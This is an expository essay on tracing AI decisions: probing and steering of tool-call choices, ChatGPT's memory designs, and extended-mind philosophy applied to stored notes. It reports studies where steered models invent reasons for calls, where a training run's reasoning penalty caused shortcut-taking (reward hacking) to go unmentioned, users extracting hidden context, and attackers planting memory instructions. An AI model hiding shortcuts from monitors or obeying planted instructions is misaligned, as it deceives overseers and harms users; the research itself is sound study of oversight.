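This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence about timing. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from the moment before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. A flip could come from steering the model during a late sentence as easily as from changing its starting state. Qwen3-4B was also easier to flip when it reasoned, with the strongest push on When2Call removing 49% of tool calls with reasoning and 18% without it. If the choice were complete before the reasoning began, the reasoning should make little difference.

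The pushes were also large. A strength of 12 adds twelve times v, the average gap between the two groups, and for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL the strength went up to 30. At a strength of four, only 3% to 16% of choices flipped. If the early state held a finished decision along this one direction, a push of four times the average gap would presumably flip more of them.

### Reasons for a choice that steering produced

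Esakkiraja and colleagues then looked at what the models wrote when steering changed their choice. Two other language models compared each steered response with the ordinary one and sorted the difference into one of six categories. Both judges agreed on the category for 161 responses in which steering had added a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented support for the call, such as a value the user had never given, or acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. In the Baby Shark example, the steered Qwen3-4B noted that its tool only changed the volume, then concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

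When steering removed a tool call, only 4 of 88 flipped responses invented support. More often, the models wavered or deliberated at length. For example, when a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one straight away. Under steering, it deliberated over whether the city name needed a state after it, then asked the user for more detail.

The researchers call this rationalisation, which suggests that the choice came first and the reasons followed. But steering was active throughout the writing, so it may instead have biased the reasoning, and the bad reasons may then have led to the call. In either case, someone reading the log would find a fluent argument and no sign of the vector that caused the change.

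### A probe that predicts the next word

A probe can score highly without detecting a decision, because a model that is about to write a name must already carry in its activations whatever it needs to write that name. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests how far this explains the success of probes.

The main task was a set of artificial logic puzzles in which a model considers several candidates and settles on one. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a probe identified that answer 18.2% of the time, which is chance. Four tokens before, the probe was right 39.3% of the time, and one token before, 85.7%. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy had fallen to 38.9%. This pattern fits a signal for the next word better than a settled decision, which should not become harder to detect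 once the model has stated it.

To separate the two, Han and colleagues looked at points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict M, the candidate the model would name next, and another to predict F, its final answer. The *emission gap* compares how far each one exceeds chance:

gap = (accuracy for M − chance for M) − (accuracy for F − chance for F).

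With K candidates, chance is 1/K for F and 1/(K − 1) for M, because M is never the right answer at these points. The gap was (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70, for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. The activations clearly revealed the upcoming name but almost nothing about the conclusion.

The probe for F could detect a weak signal. When the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from about 22% to 32%. It could still have missed a fainter signal or one in a different form.

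Han and colleagues also report a contrasting case. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and used probes that could draw on everything the model had processed so far to predict its final answer and the next option it would mention. At points where these two differed, the probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next mention beat it by only 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was detecting the answer the model would give and not just which option was correct.

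How much this tells us about the tool choice depends on where the probe is applied. At the end of the reasoning, the model is about to write the tool call or the reply, so a score near 1 there may reflect only the next token. Just before the reasoning, the model is about to write an opening such as "The user said", which is much the same whether or not it will call a tool. The early scores therefore need a different explanation, which the prompt may provide.

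### A choice that forms late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model was Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning.

Mendi and Bent compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and the classifier 0.631, so the activations added little to what could be predicted from the text. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. The objection about the next word applies to that final score, and by then the model may also have written down its conclusion. The earlier scores, which barely changed, are more informative because a decision made at the outset should have been visible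 in them. On longer, more realistic conversations, however, they found a modest early signal beyond the text.

They also trained a version of the model to give its decision without any reasoning. For this version, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997, which is expected because the next token was the decision.

Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model towards its behaviour without reasoning, when it speaks at almost every opportunity. Compared with filler, the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest but reliable influence.

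The word-based comparison matters for the tool study because whether a request needs a tool often depends on whether a listed tool fits it. A classifier given only the prompt might predict this quite well, but the main results in *Therefore I am. I Think* include no such comparison. Mendi and Bent also found that a probe can learn to recognise the kind of source an example came from. In their data, many of the silent moments came from ordinary chat and the moments for speaking came from specially written scenarios, so they compared examples within one kind. The BFCL collection in the tool study combined a set of requests that no listed tool could meet with a set of simple requests that a listed tool could meet, so a probe might have learned to tell the two sets apart.

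### Differences that could reconcile the results

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B showed an early answer on the multiple-choice questions but a late decision in the group conversations. Qwen3.5-4B gave no early sign of its answer to the puzzles, but it did give one on the multiple-choice questions in an exploratory run.

The task is a more likely explanation. A model can often determine in one pass that a volume control won't play a song, or recall a fact for a multiple-choice question. A puzzle that chains several rules together is harder to solve that way. Llama 3.1 8B got 17.8% of the puzzles right when it answered directly, which is chance, and 51.1% when it first wrote out its reasoning. There may have been no answer for an early probe to find. It seems plausible that models lean towards a choice early when the prompt nearly determines it, and form the choice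 as they write when they need the text to work it out.

The results also come from different positions in the text. The tool study's main evidence comes from just before the reasoning, while the puzzle study's comes from just before a wrong candidate, where a signal for the next word is bound to be strong. The multiple-choice test used many positions and a more powerful probe. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running two models on both tasks under the same conditions. The attempt failed because the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles. Han and colleagues note that this failure is not evidence that the information is missing.

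Their own attempt at steering also failed. It changed none of 400 final answers, even when applied just before the model answered, so they drew no conclusion from it. In another exploratory test, they replaced the whole hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. An experimenter can therefore strongly control what a model writes next without changing its final answer. A better test of the tool choice would steer only before the reasoning starts and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt.

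### A secret with nowhere to keep it

These studies look for the moment when a model made a choice, but in some conversations it may never have made one. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that tells the user it has picked a secret word, which the user then tries to guess letter by letter. In the standard chat set-up the paper describes, the application discards the model's reasoning after each turn. If the model chose a word in that reasoning, the word is gone by the next guess.

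They prove that a chatbot with access only to the visible conversation can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Suppose the board shows "_AT" and the user guesses C. If the secret is CAT, the host must say yes, and if it is BAT, the host must say no. The visible history H and the guess x are the same in both cases, so the model's reply y comes from the same distribution,

y ~ π(· | H, x),

and this can't be correct in both. The proof needs the secret to be open until the game begins. A model whose weights led it to the same word every time would escape the problem, because the weights would in effect store the secret.

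To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues played four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the others and had not given the secret away earlier. Replay extends this branching idea by restarting a whole agent from a recorded state. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the range of pass rates across four open models, with 50 runs for each model and game.

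| What the model could draw on | Word game | Illness game |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that it chose when to rewrite | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| Private notes that it had to update every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems didn't help much because they store what appears in the conversation, and the secret never appeared there. Private notes usually solved the problem in the word game. The illness game was harder, and one model, Qwen3 32B, often revealed the illness and scored no more than 20% with any method.

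A low pass rate doesn't prove that a model hadn't chosen a word. Some models rejected every candidate, including the word they had just revealed in another branch, which could come from a tendency not to confirm any guess. But the same models did much better in the word game once they had somewhere to store the word, so the lack of storage is the most likely cause of most failures in that game.

This gives an investigator reason to doubt a model's account of its past choices. If asked in the fifth turn which word it chose in the first, the model will name one that fits the board, but it may not have chosen that word until it was asked. A probe on the first turn might find nothing because the model hadn't yet chosen a word. Private notes give the investigator a real record of the choice, provided the investigator can read them. Baldelli and colleagues warn that users and providers can't easily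 examine such notes unless someone sets up monitoring.

### Written reasoning as a record

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts can strongly affect the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that control cars and robots. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera images the same, the model's navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the model followed the text it was given, though its own text might only have repeated what the images had already led it to do. Lin and colleagues also trained models to act first and explain afterwards, and these performed better. An explanation written after an action can't have caused it.

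Even when the reasoning is necessary, it can be hard to tell which parts mattered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek et al., 2026) examined solutions to mathematical problems that the models could rarely solve without reasoning. It counted a step as important if the model no longer reached the right answer without it. Probes on the models' activations distinguished important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was given the full text and was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method that labelled the steps also used the model's internals, which may have favoured the probes, and a current model might read the text better. Even so, the important steps are evidently not obvious from a complete transcript.

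Developers rely on this text to supervise models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one model reviews another's actions and reasoning. The institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Training can cause some of that loss. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions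 increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the penalised run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

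An admission in the reasoning is therefore better evidence than the absence of one. Someone who searched the reasoning for admissions could have found almost nine in ten shortcuts at the start of Google's run, but fewer than two in three by the end. The reasoning would not have shown this change, so an investigator would also need to know how the developer had trained the model.

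## ChatGPT's memory of its users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has hundreds of millions of users, and since April 2024 it has been able to keep information about them between conversations. The reasoning a model writes before a tool call usually concerns one task, but a note in ChatGPT's memory can affect answers months later, in conversations about something else. Someone who gets an odd answer may therefore want to know what ChatGPT has recorded about them and in which conversation.

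OpenAI changed the design of this memory in April 2025 and again in June 2026. Both changes made the memory more useful but also made it harder to trace an answer back to something the user typed.

### A dated list

The first version was a list of short entries called *saved memories*. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), which describes all three designs, ChatGPT wrote these entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The model saved an entry by calling a tool named "bio". Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shows that the list was part of the hidden text given to the model at the start of each conversation, with a date beside every entry. Users could read the list in their settings and delete what they didn't want.

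Because the model saved entries through a tool, each one left a trace in the conversation where it began. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these traces in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* to study what ChatGPT had saved about 80 people. The participants were regular users recruited through a site for paid research. They requested their ChatGPT histories under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them. The researchers searched the histories for the confirmation that the bio tool returned after an update. They followed a link from each confirmation to the model's call, which contained the entry, and then to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

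To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request. In the other 96%, the model had called the tool without one.

A word search is a rough test. It would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and the terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. It could also count a question about how to save money as a request. But requests would have to be about twelve times as common as in the search results for users to have started even half of the entries. Instructions were evidently rare among OpenAI's "strong cues". In one example, ChatGPT saved a memory after a user typed "I prefer work life balance". Someone other than the user could also prompt an entry. Rehberger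 warns that an attacker could hide instructions in outside material to make the model call the tool without the user's consent.

### How closely the entries matched what users wrote

Dash and colleagues compared the entries with the users' own words in two main ways. They measured what share of an entry's words also appeared in the earlier text, and they had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rate how well that text supported the entry, from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated).

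| Text compared with the entry | Average share of the entry's words found | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that prompted the entry | 47% | 3.4 |
| Also the user's earlier messages in that conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| Also earlier entries from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| Also entries from past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

According to the paper's summary, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user said. That figure comes from the last row, where the comparison text includes entries that ChatGPT wrote, which share stock words like "user" and "wants". Adding the earlier entries from the same conversation raised the overlap by seven percentage points but left the rating unchanged, so the extra matches seem to have added no support. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." If any older entry began with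 "User likes", every word of the new one would count as grounded, though GPT-4o rated it only weakly supported.

The ratings are a better guide to accuracy. When given the fullest history, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were probably rated too low, because the information may have been in an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't access.

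GPT-4o also labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. The 7% is more relevant to that policy, because the 28% includes ordinary details such as names. Both figures are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on this task. Just over half of the entries recorded a mental state, usually a wish or a goal, though one noted a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

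The content of ChatGPT's memory entries was fairly predictable. Dash and colleagues gave smaller, openly available models ten examples of messages with the resulting entries, then asked them to write entries for new messages. Human raters found about 84% of these entries highly similar to ChatGPT's own. An investigator with a transcript of a conversation but no memory list could use such a model to guess what ChatGPT might have saved, but not whether it had saved anything.

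The participants were few and mostly from Europe and the United States, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. The study also covers only entries written through the bio tool. It predates the 2026 design, and its method would not work on notes that a background process writes outside any conversation.

### A profile written in the background

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a process called *dreaming*, which read a user's chat history and wrote its own notes to supplement the saved list. Users didn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything, and at first they had no page where they could inspect the notes.

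In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes noticing the change when he gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the name of the Californian town where Willison lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting in the photograph and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

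Memory is the likely source of the sign, but the model's explanation doesn't prove it. As the hangman experiments showed, a model can give a plausible account of a choice after the fact. OpenAI's models could also sometimes work out where a photograph was taken. Willison had to restart a separate test of that ability after realising that the model could get the location from past chats. For the dog picture, the decisive test would have been to repeat the request several times with memory switched off and see whether the sign still appeared. ChatGPT produced a picture without the sign when told to remove it, but that shows only that it followed the new instruction.

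### Asking the model to print its own context

Since OpenAI didn't display the notes, Rehberger and Willison asked the model to reproduce the hidden text it had received. Embrace The Red describes several sections below the saved list. One contained notes on how the user liked answers written, another summarised past topics, and a third listed facts about the user. There were also account statistics, including the device, the average message length and the share of conversations with each model. For each of about 40 recent conversations, the text also gave the time, a short title and everything the user had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.

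Both had expected ChatGPT to search old conversations when needed. Rehberger asked it three times about specific topics from about a year earlier, and its replies showed no knowledge of those conversations. The evidence suggested that the notes were added to every new conversation, relevant or not. The three failed attempts are consistent with this, but they don't rule out a search that worked poorly.

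A model's printout of its own context is weak evidence by itself, because the model can invent text that looks right. Rehberger saw one overview that mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never taken place, apparently because recent conversations had discussed memory. At other times, the model put items from the lower sections into the saved list. This can mislead anyone tracing an entry, because the section indicates whether the model saved it during a conversation or the background process wrote it later.

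There are still good reasons to believe the general picture. Rehberger got similar results from two accounts, and Willison got detailed notes from a third. The matching headings are weak evidence, because Willison's request named them in advance. But both printouts also contained the same obscure model name, "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116", in their usage statistics, which the request could not have suggested. Willison's printout also listed the user as active on "2 days in the last 1 day" and on 8 of the last 7. A program that counted calendar dates could produce these numbers, even though they look invented, because 24 hours can touch two dates and seven days can touch eight.

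The reconstructions are therefore most reliable where the user could check a detail or where separate accounts agreed. They can't establish the exact wording of the notes or whether the printout was complete. They describe the system as of spring 2025, but later reports have sometimes applied them to a newer design.

### The 2026 version of dreaming

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began releasing a version in which the background process no longer needs the saved list. The process reads many conversations together, picks up details the user mentions in passing and revises what it wrote earlier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the visible result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The profile replaces the list of separate facts, although some users can still switch back to saved memories in their settings.

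OpenAI describes only in general terms how this memory reaches the model. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that the application inserts it into the hidden text at the start of every conversation. The article bases this on research that the security company Tenable published in November 2025, before the new version existed. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, states that ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every response but looks for relevant context when that is likely to help. ChatGPT may therefore now do some of the searching that Rehberger could not find in 2025.

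The main benefit for users is that ChatGPT is more likely to use the right information without a reminder. OpenAI tested three abilities by giving ChatGPT prompts that depended on earlier conversations. In the first test, the answer had to use a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. In the second, it had to respect a preference, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third used prompts whose right answer changes over time.

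In OpenAI's results, which The Decoder reports, the success rate for facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 design to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. For preferences, it rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026. For prompts that depended on time, it rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. About one in six prompts about facts and one in four about time still failed in 2026. The scores are for final answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from a better profile and how much from better use of it. If OpenAI also changed the model that wrote the answers, that may explain some of the gain.

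An example in OpenAI's post shows why memories need to be kept up to date. A user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT assumes the user is still in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning, and recommends 24-hour restaurants. With an updated one, it suggests places near the user's home in California. The user could have prevented the mistake by deleting the old entry, but few people are likely to do that after every trip. OpenAI can also offer the new version to free users because it cut the computing needed to serve them roughly fivefold.

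### What users can check

In the 2026 version, users can see part of what the background process has written. A page called the memory summary gives an overview, which they can correct or add to. OpenAI also suggests that users ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, much as Rehberger and Willison did. The answer presumably carries some of the same risks, since a model writes it.

The summary is incomplete by design. According to OpenAI's help page, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Those sources can include past chats, files, and connected services such as Gmail. ChatGPT may therefore have a record of a user's allergy even if the summary doesn't mention it.

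A second control is a list called Sources, which may appear below a response when ChatGPT has used personal information. The user can open the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed. The list is more useful for tracing an answer than anything in the 2025 design, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped the response. ChatGPT also omits the list when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a support worker or researcher who receives the link can't see the sources.

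Another option, "Don't mention this again", makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information but does not remove the original source, which could mislead someone who expects the option to delete it. Deleting the original chat doesn't necessarily remove a separate memory made from it.

### Why a rewritten profile is harder to trace

Suppose the user with the nut allergy mentions it in March and writes in June that a doctor has found they aren't allergic to peanuts. A dated list would contain two entries, the second correcting part of the first. A background process might combine them into "You avoid tree nuts but can eat peanuts." The combined entry is better for booking a restaurant, because the model can't use the older entry by mistake.

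Suppose the June message was about the user's sister, and the process misread it. On the list, the mistaken entry would have its own date, so the user could look for the conversation it came from. The combined sentence mixes something true from March with something false from June, and its wording doesn't show that it had two sources. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that people can easily spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption made by the system is much harder to see.

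Even a correct update can change a memory from a record of a plan to a record of an event. In OpenAI's example, a note about a planned trip to Singapore is changed after the trip to say that the user went there in July 2026. If the user cancelled the trip without mentioning it, an update based only on the date would make the note false. An entry dated May that records a plan for July would still be an accurate record of what the user said in May, even if it is no use for choosing a restaurant in August.

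Rewriting the profile can also remove the evidence before anyone looks for it. A user who complains in October about an answer from September will see the October profile, which may no longer contain the sentence that affected the answer. OpenAI lists version history as a control that some users have for saved memories, but does not list it for the memory summary.

Users can still measure the effect of the memory as a whole. Before starting a temporary chat, they can choose whether it uses their existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, so repeated trials won't change the profile. Someone could apply the counterfactual test to all of this information at once by asking for a restaurant ten times with personalisation and ten times without, then comparing how many answers avoid nuts. A large difference would show that personal information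 mattered, but not which sentence in the profile was responsible, and the custom instructions or plugins could have caused it instead. A user could try to isolate the allergy by changing it to a shellfish allergy in the summary, but ChatGPT would still have access to the original chat, and the background process might revise other parts of the memory in response.

Testing whether the June message caused the sentence in the profile is even harder. A clean test would require rerunning the background process without the message and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI could do this if it had kept the earlier state of the memory and the conversations that the process read. A user who deletes the message and waits for the profile to change is running a much weaker test, since other conversations will have affected the profile in the meantime.

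The memory of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is easier to inspect. Reece, a blogger who reviewed ChatGPT's memories after the June update, notes that Codex keeps its memory in many Markdown files, a simple text format, and calls this "fairly transparent". Users can open these files and read the stored text, whereas ChatGPT shows only a summary of it. They can also copy a file before a task and compare the two versions afterwards to find any changed lines, even if the agent rewrote the whole file. The comparison would not show why a line changed unless the agent had also recorded which conversation it was working from.

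## Otto's notebook and whether a stored note is a belief

An engineer who finds the line "allergic to nuts" in an assistant's memory file knows what the system has stored, but it is less clear whether the assistant believes that the user has an allergy or only has a file containing those words. Philosophers have argued since 1998 about a similar question for people who rely on written notes. Their criteria are useful here because most concern things an investigator can measure, such as how often the notes affect what someone does.

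### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address in the notebook and walks there too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory, since people have many beliefs that they aren't thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. They rely on what Clark later called the parity principle, which holds that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would count it as part of thinking were it inside the head. The notebook keeps the address until Otto needs it, and he then walks to 53rd Street because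 of what is written in it, just as Inga walks there because of what she remembers.

A natural objection is that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, and learns the address when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge* and answers that one could equally describe Inga as believing only that her memory contains the address. Nobody describes her this way, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory.

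Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake, and so walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same. A developer can create a real pair like this by connecting one AI model to two memory stores, one listing a nut allergy and the other a shellfish allergy, and can then compare the bookings. The weights are identical, so a consistent difference must come from the stores.

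Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make "belief" the right word:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial but have doubts about the fourth, since a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also allow that some borderline cases may have no definite answer.

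### Objections to the notebook as memory

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscle.

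Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, argue that whether something is cognitive depends on its own nature, and that cognition requires *non-derived content*, which is meaning that does not depend on a social convention. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a street because English speakers use them that way, whereas no convention gives Inga's brain states their meaning. Unlike Inga, Otto also has to find a page and read it. Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could in principle extend beyond a brain, but deny that it does so in any actual case of human tool use.

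Clark replies that his claim concerns the notebook's role within a larger system. The notebook does not think by itself, but neither does a single neuron. He answers the demand for non-derived content by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would surely call this memory, although the words have their meaning by convention. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams, who wrote with Aizawa) and Maher also reject the charge of fallacy, but they think it raises a good question about when thinking spreads across connected parts. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaningful activity.

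The objection about content is harder to apply to an AI system than to Otto, because it is unclear whether anything in a language model has non-derived content. If nothing does, the facts in a model's weights aren't beliefs by this standard either, so the objection doesn't distinguish the memory file from the weights.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, objects that the first three conditions are too easy to meet. Anyone with a telephone can easily reach directory assistance, and most callers trust it. By those conditions, such a person believes the correct number for everyone in the directory. The fourth condition avoids this absurd result, but it relies on a conscious act inside the person. That treats what happens in the head as special again, and it seems more natural to say that Otto uses his notebook as a tool.

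Rupert also points to psychological experiments in which memory behaves unlike a notebook. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally. The experimenter then announces that everyone has divorced and remarried, so John is now with Mary. People learn the new list more slowly than the first because the old pairs interfere, but someone who writes down both lists doesn't have this problem. People also remember the pair "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence connecting the words than if they read one supplied by the experimenter. A notebook would record both sentences equally well. Rupert concludes that memory and notes are different kinds of thing for the purposes of science.

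*In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) objects that this argument makes the fine details of human memory the standard for all thinking. Wheeler proposes first defining thinking without mentioning where it happens, and then seeing what fits the definition. Following the philosopher Mark Rowlands, he admits that the exchange leads to a deadlock. The notebook and the memory do the same job only when described coarsely, so whether the notebook qualifies depends on how much detail the definition includes.

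An assistant might fall between human memory and Otto's notebook. Its store would keep both lists of couples perfectly, but if retrieval put both into the context, the model could still confuse John's former wife with his present one. An investigator running Rupert's test could then find interference in the system's answers but not in its files.

### The conditions applied to an assistant

An assistant's design determines whether it consults a profile line such as "Dietary: allergic to nuts" as regularly as Otto consults his notebook. An application that inserts the whole profile into every conversation meets the first condition almost automatically. If the model must decide to open the file that holds the profile, it may book a restaurant without reading the profile. Clark and Chalmers write that notes count less clearly as beliefs if their owner sometimes answers "I don't know" to a question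 that the notes could settle.

Even a system that always searches its store may miss the line. The request "find us a table for Friday" doesn't mention food allergies, so a search for similar wording could return notes about Fridays instead. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose brain has a poor connection to her memory. They still credit her with the belief if she can reach the information, but are more reluctant if she has to struggle and gets mixed results. An investigator can measure how reliably an assistant reaches the line by the share of relevant conversations in which retrieval finds it.

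Whether the model accepts a note automatically is less certain, because it also has information in its weights. Suppose a note records that a museum has moved to 54th Street, but the model learned "53rd Street" in training. It may still give the old address even with the note in its context. Two notes can also conflict, as when the March entry lists a nut allergy and a June entry lists peanuts as safe. The model can't accept both, and neither could Otto if two of his pages gave different addresses.

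These conditions combine into a rough measure. If r is the share of relevant cases in which retrieval finds the note, and f is the share of those in which the model follows it, the model follows the retrieved note in r × f of all relevant cases. If r and f are both 0.9, that is 81%. No particular percentage separates a belief from a mere note, but a low r calls for better retrieval, while a low f calls for a change in how the model treats what it retrieves.

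A developer may not want f to be as high as possible. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose objection Clark discusses, points out that notebooks are in a shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their owners have reason to check what they read. Memory stores have the same weakness. AAIF's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* describes a test in which labelling stored context as another agent's work reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. This warning made the system safer by making acceptance less automatic, although a third is still a high failure rate.

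Xu and colleagues give a simple model of how this risk builds up. If each contact with outside material has a probability p of leaving a harmful note that the system could later retrieve, the chance of at least one such note after N contacts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the risk is about 63%. This calculation is valid only if the contacts are independent and nobody detects or deletes the notes, so it overstates the risk for a system with good checks. It still shows why a property that makes Otto's notes resemble beliefs can be dangerous in an assistant that reads the web.

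The condition about past acceptance is the hardest to apply, since nobody knows whether a language model consciously accepts anything. A weaker version would require only that the note exist because the system earlier took the information from its user. The allergy line would meet this condition, but a note planted by an attacker's web page would not. The two lines might look identical in the file, so the investigator would need a record of how each one got there.

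### Stored notes, operative notes and memos

Otto's conditions describe how he generally uses his notebook, so they don't establish whether a particular entry affected a particular walk. *Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper on memory in AI agents, makes the same distinction between stored memory and operative context. It defines *silent contextual misalignment* as a failure in which an agent acts on an inappropriate operative context and the user can't see the mismatch. For example, an assistant might apply the sister's allergy to the user's own booking and show the user only the restaurant's name.

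The paper proposes testing whether an agent can revise its information when notes conflict, keep each note within its proper scope, select what the current task requires, and preserve uncertainty. If the user wrote "I might be allergic to nuts", for example, a summary could lose the uncertainty by dropping "might". A test that checks only whether the agent can recall the word "nuts" would not detect failures in any of these abilities.

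Xu and colleagues instead distinguish retrieved text, which they call a *memo*, from *internalized memory*, a lasting change in the model such as new weights. They compare a memo to a lesson written in a diary, which helps only if the present situation reminds the diary's owner to look it up. An agent starts every session with the same weights, however many notes it has accumulated.

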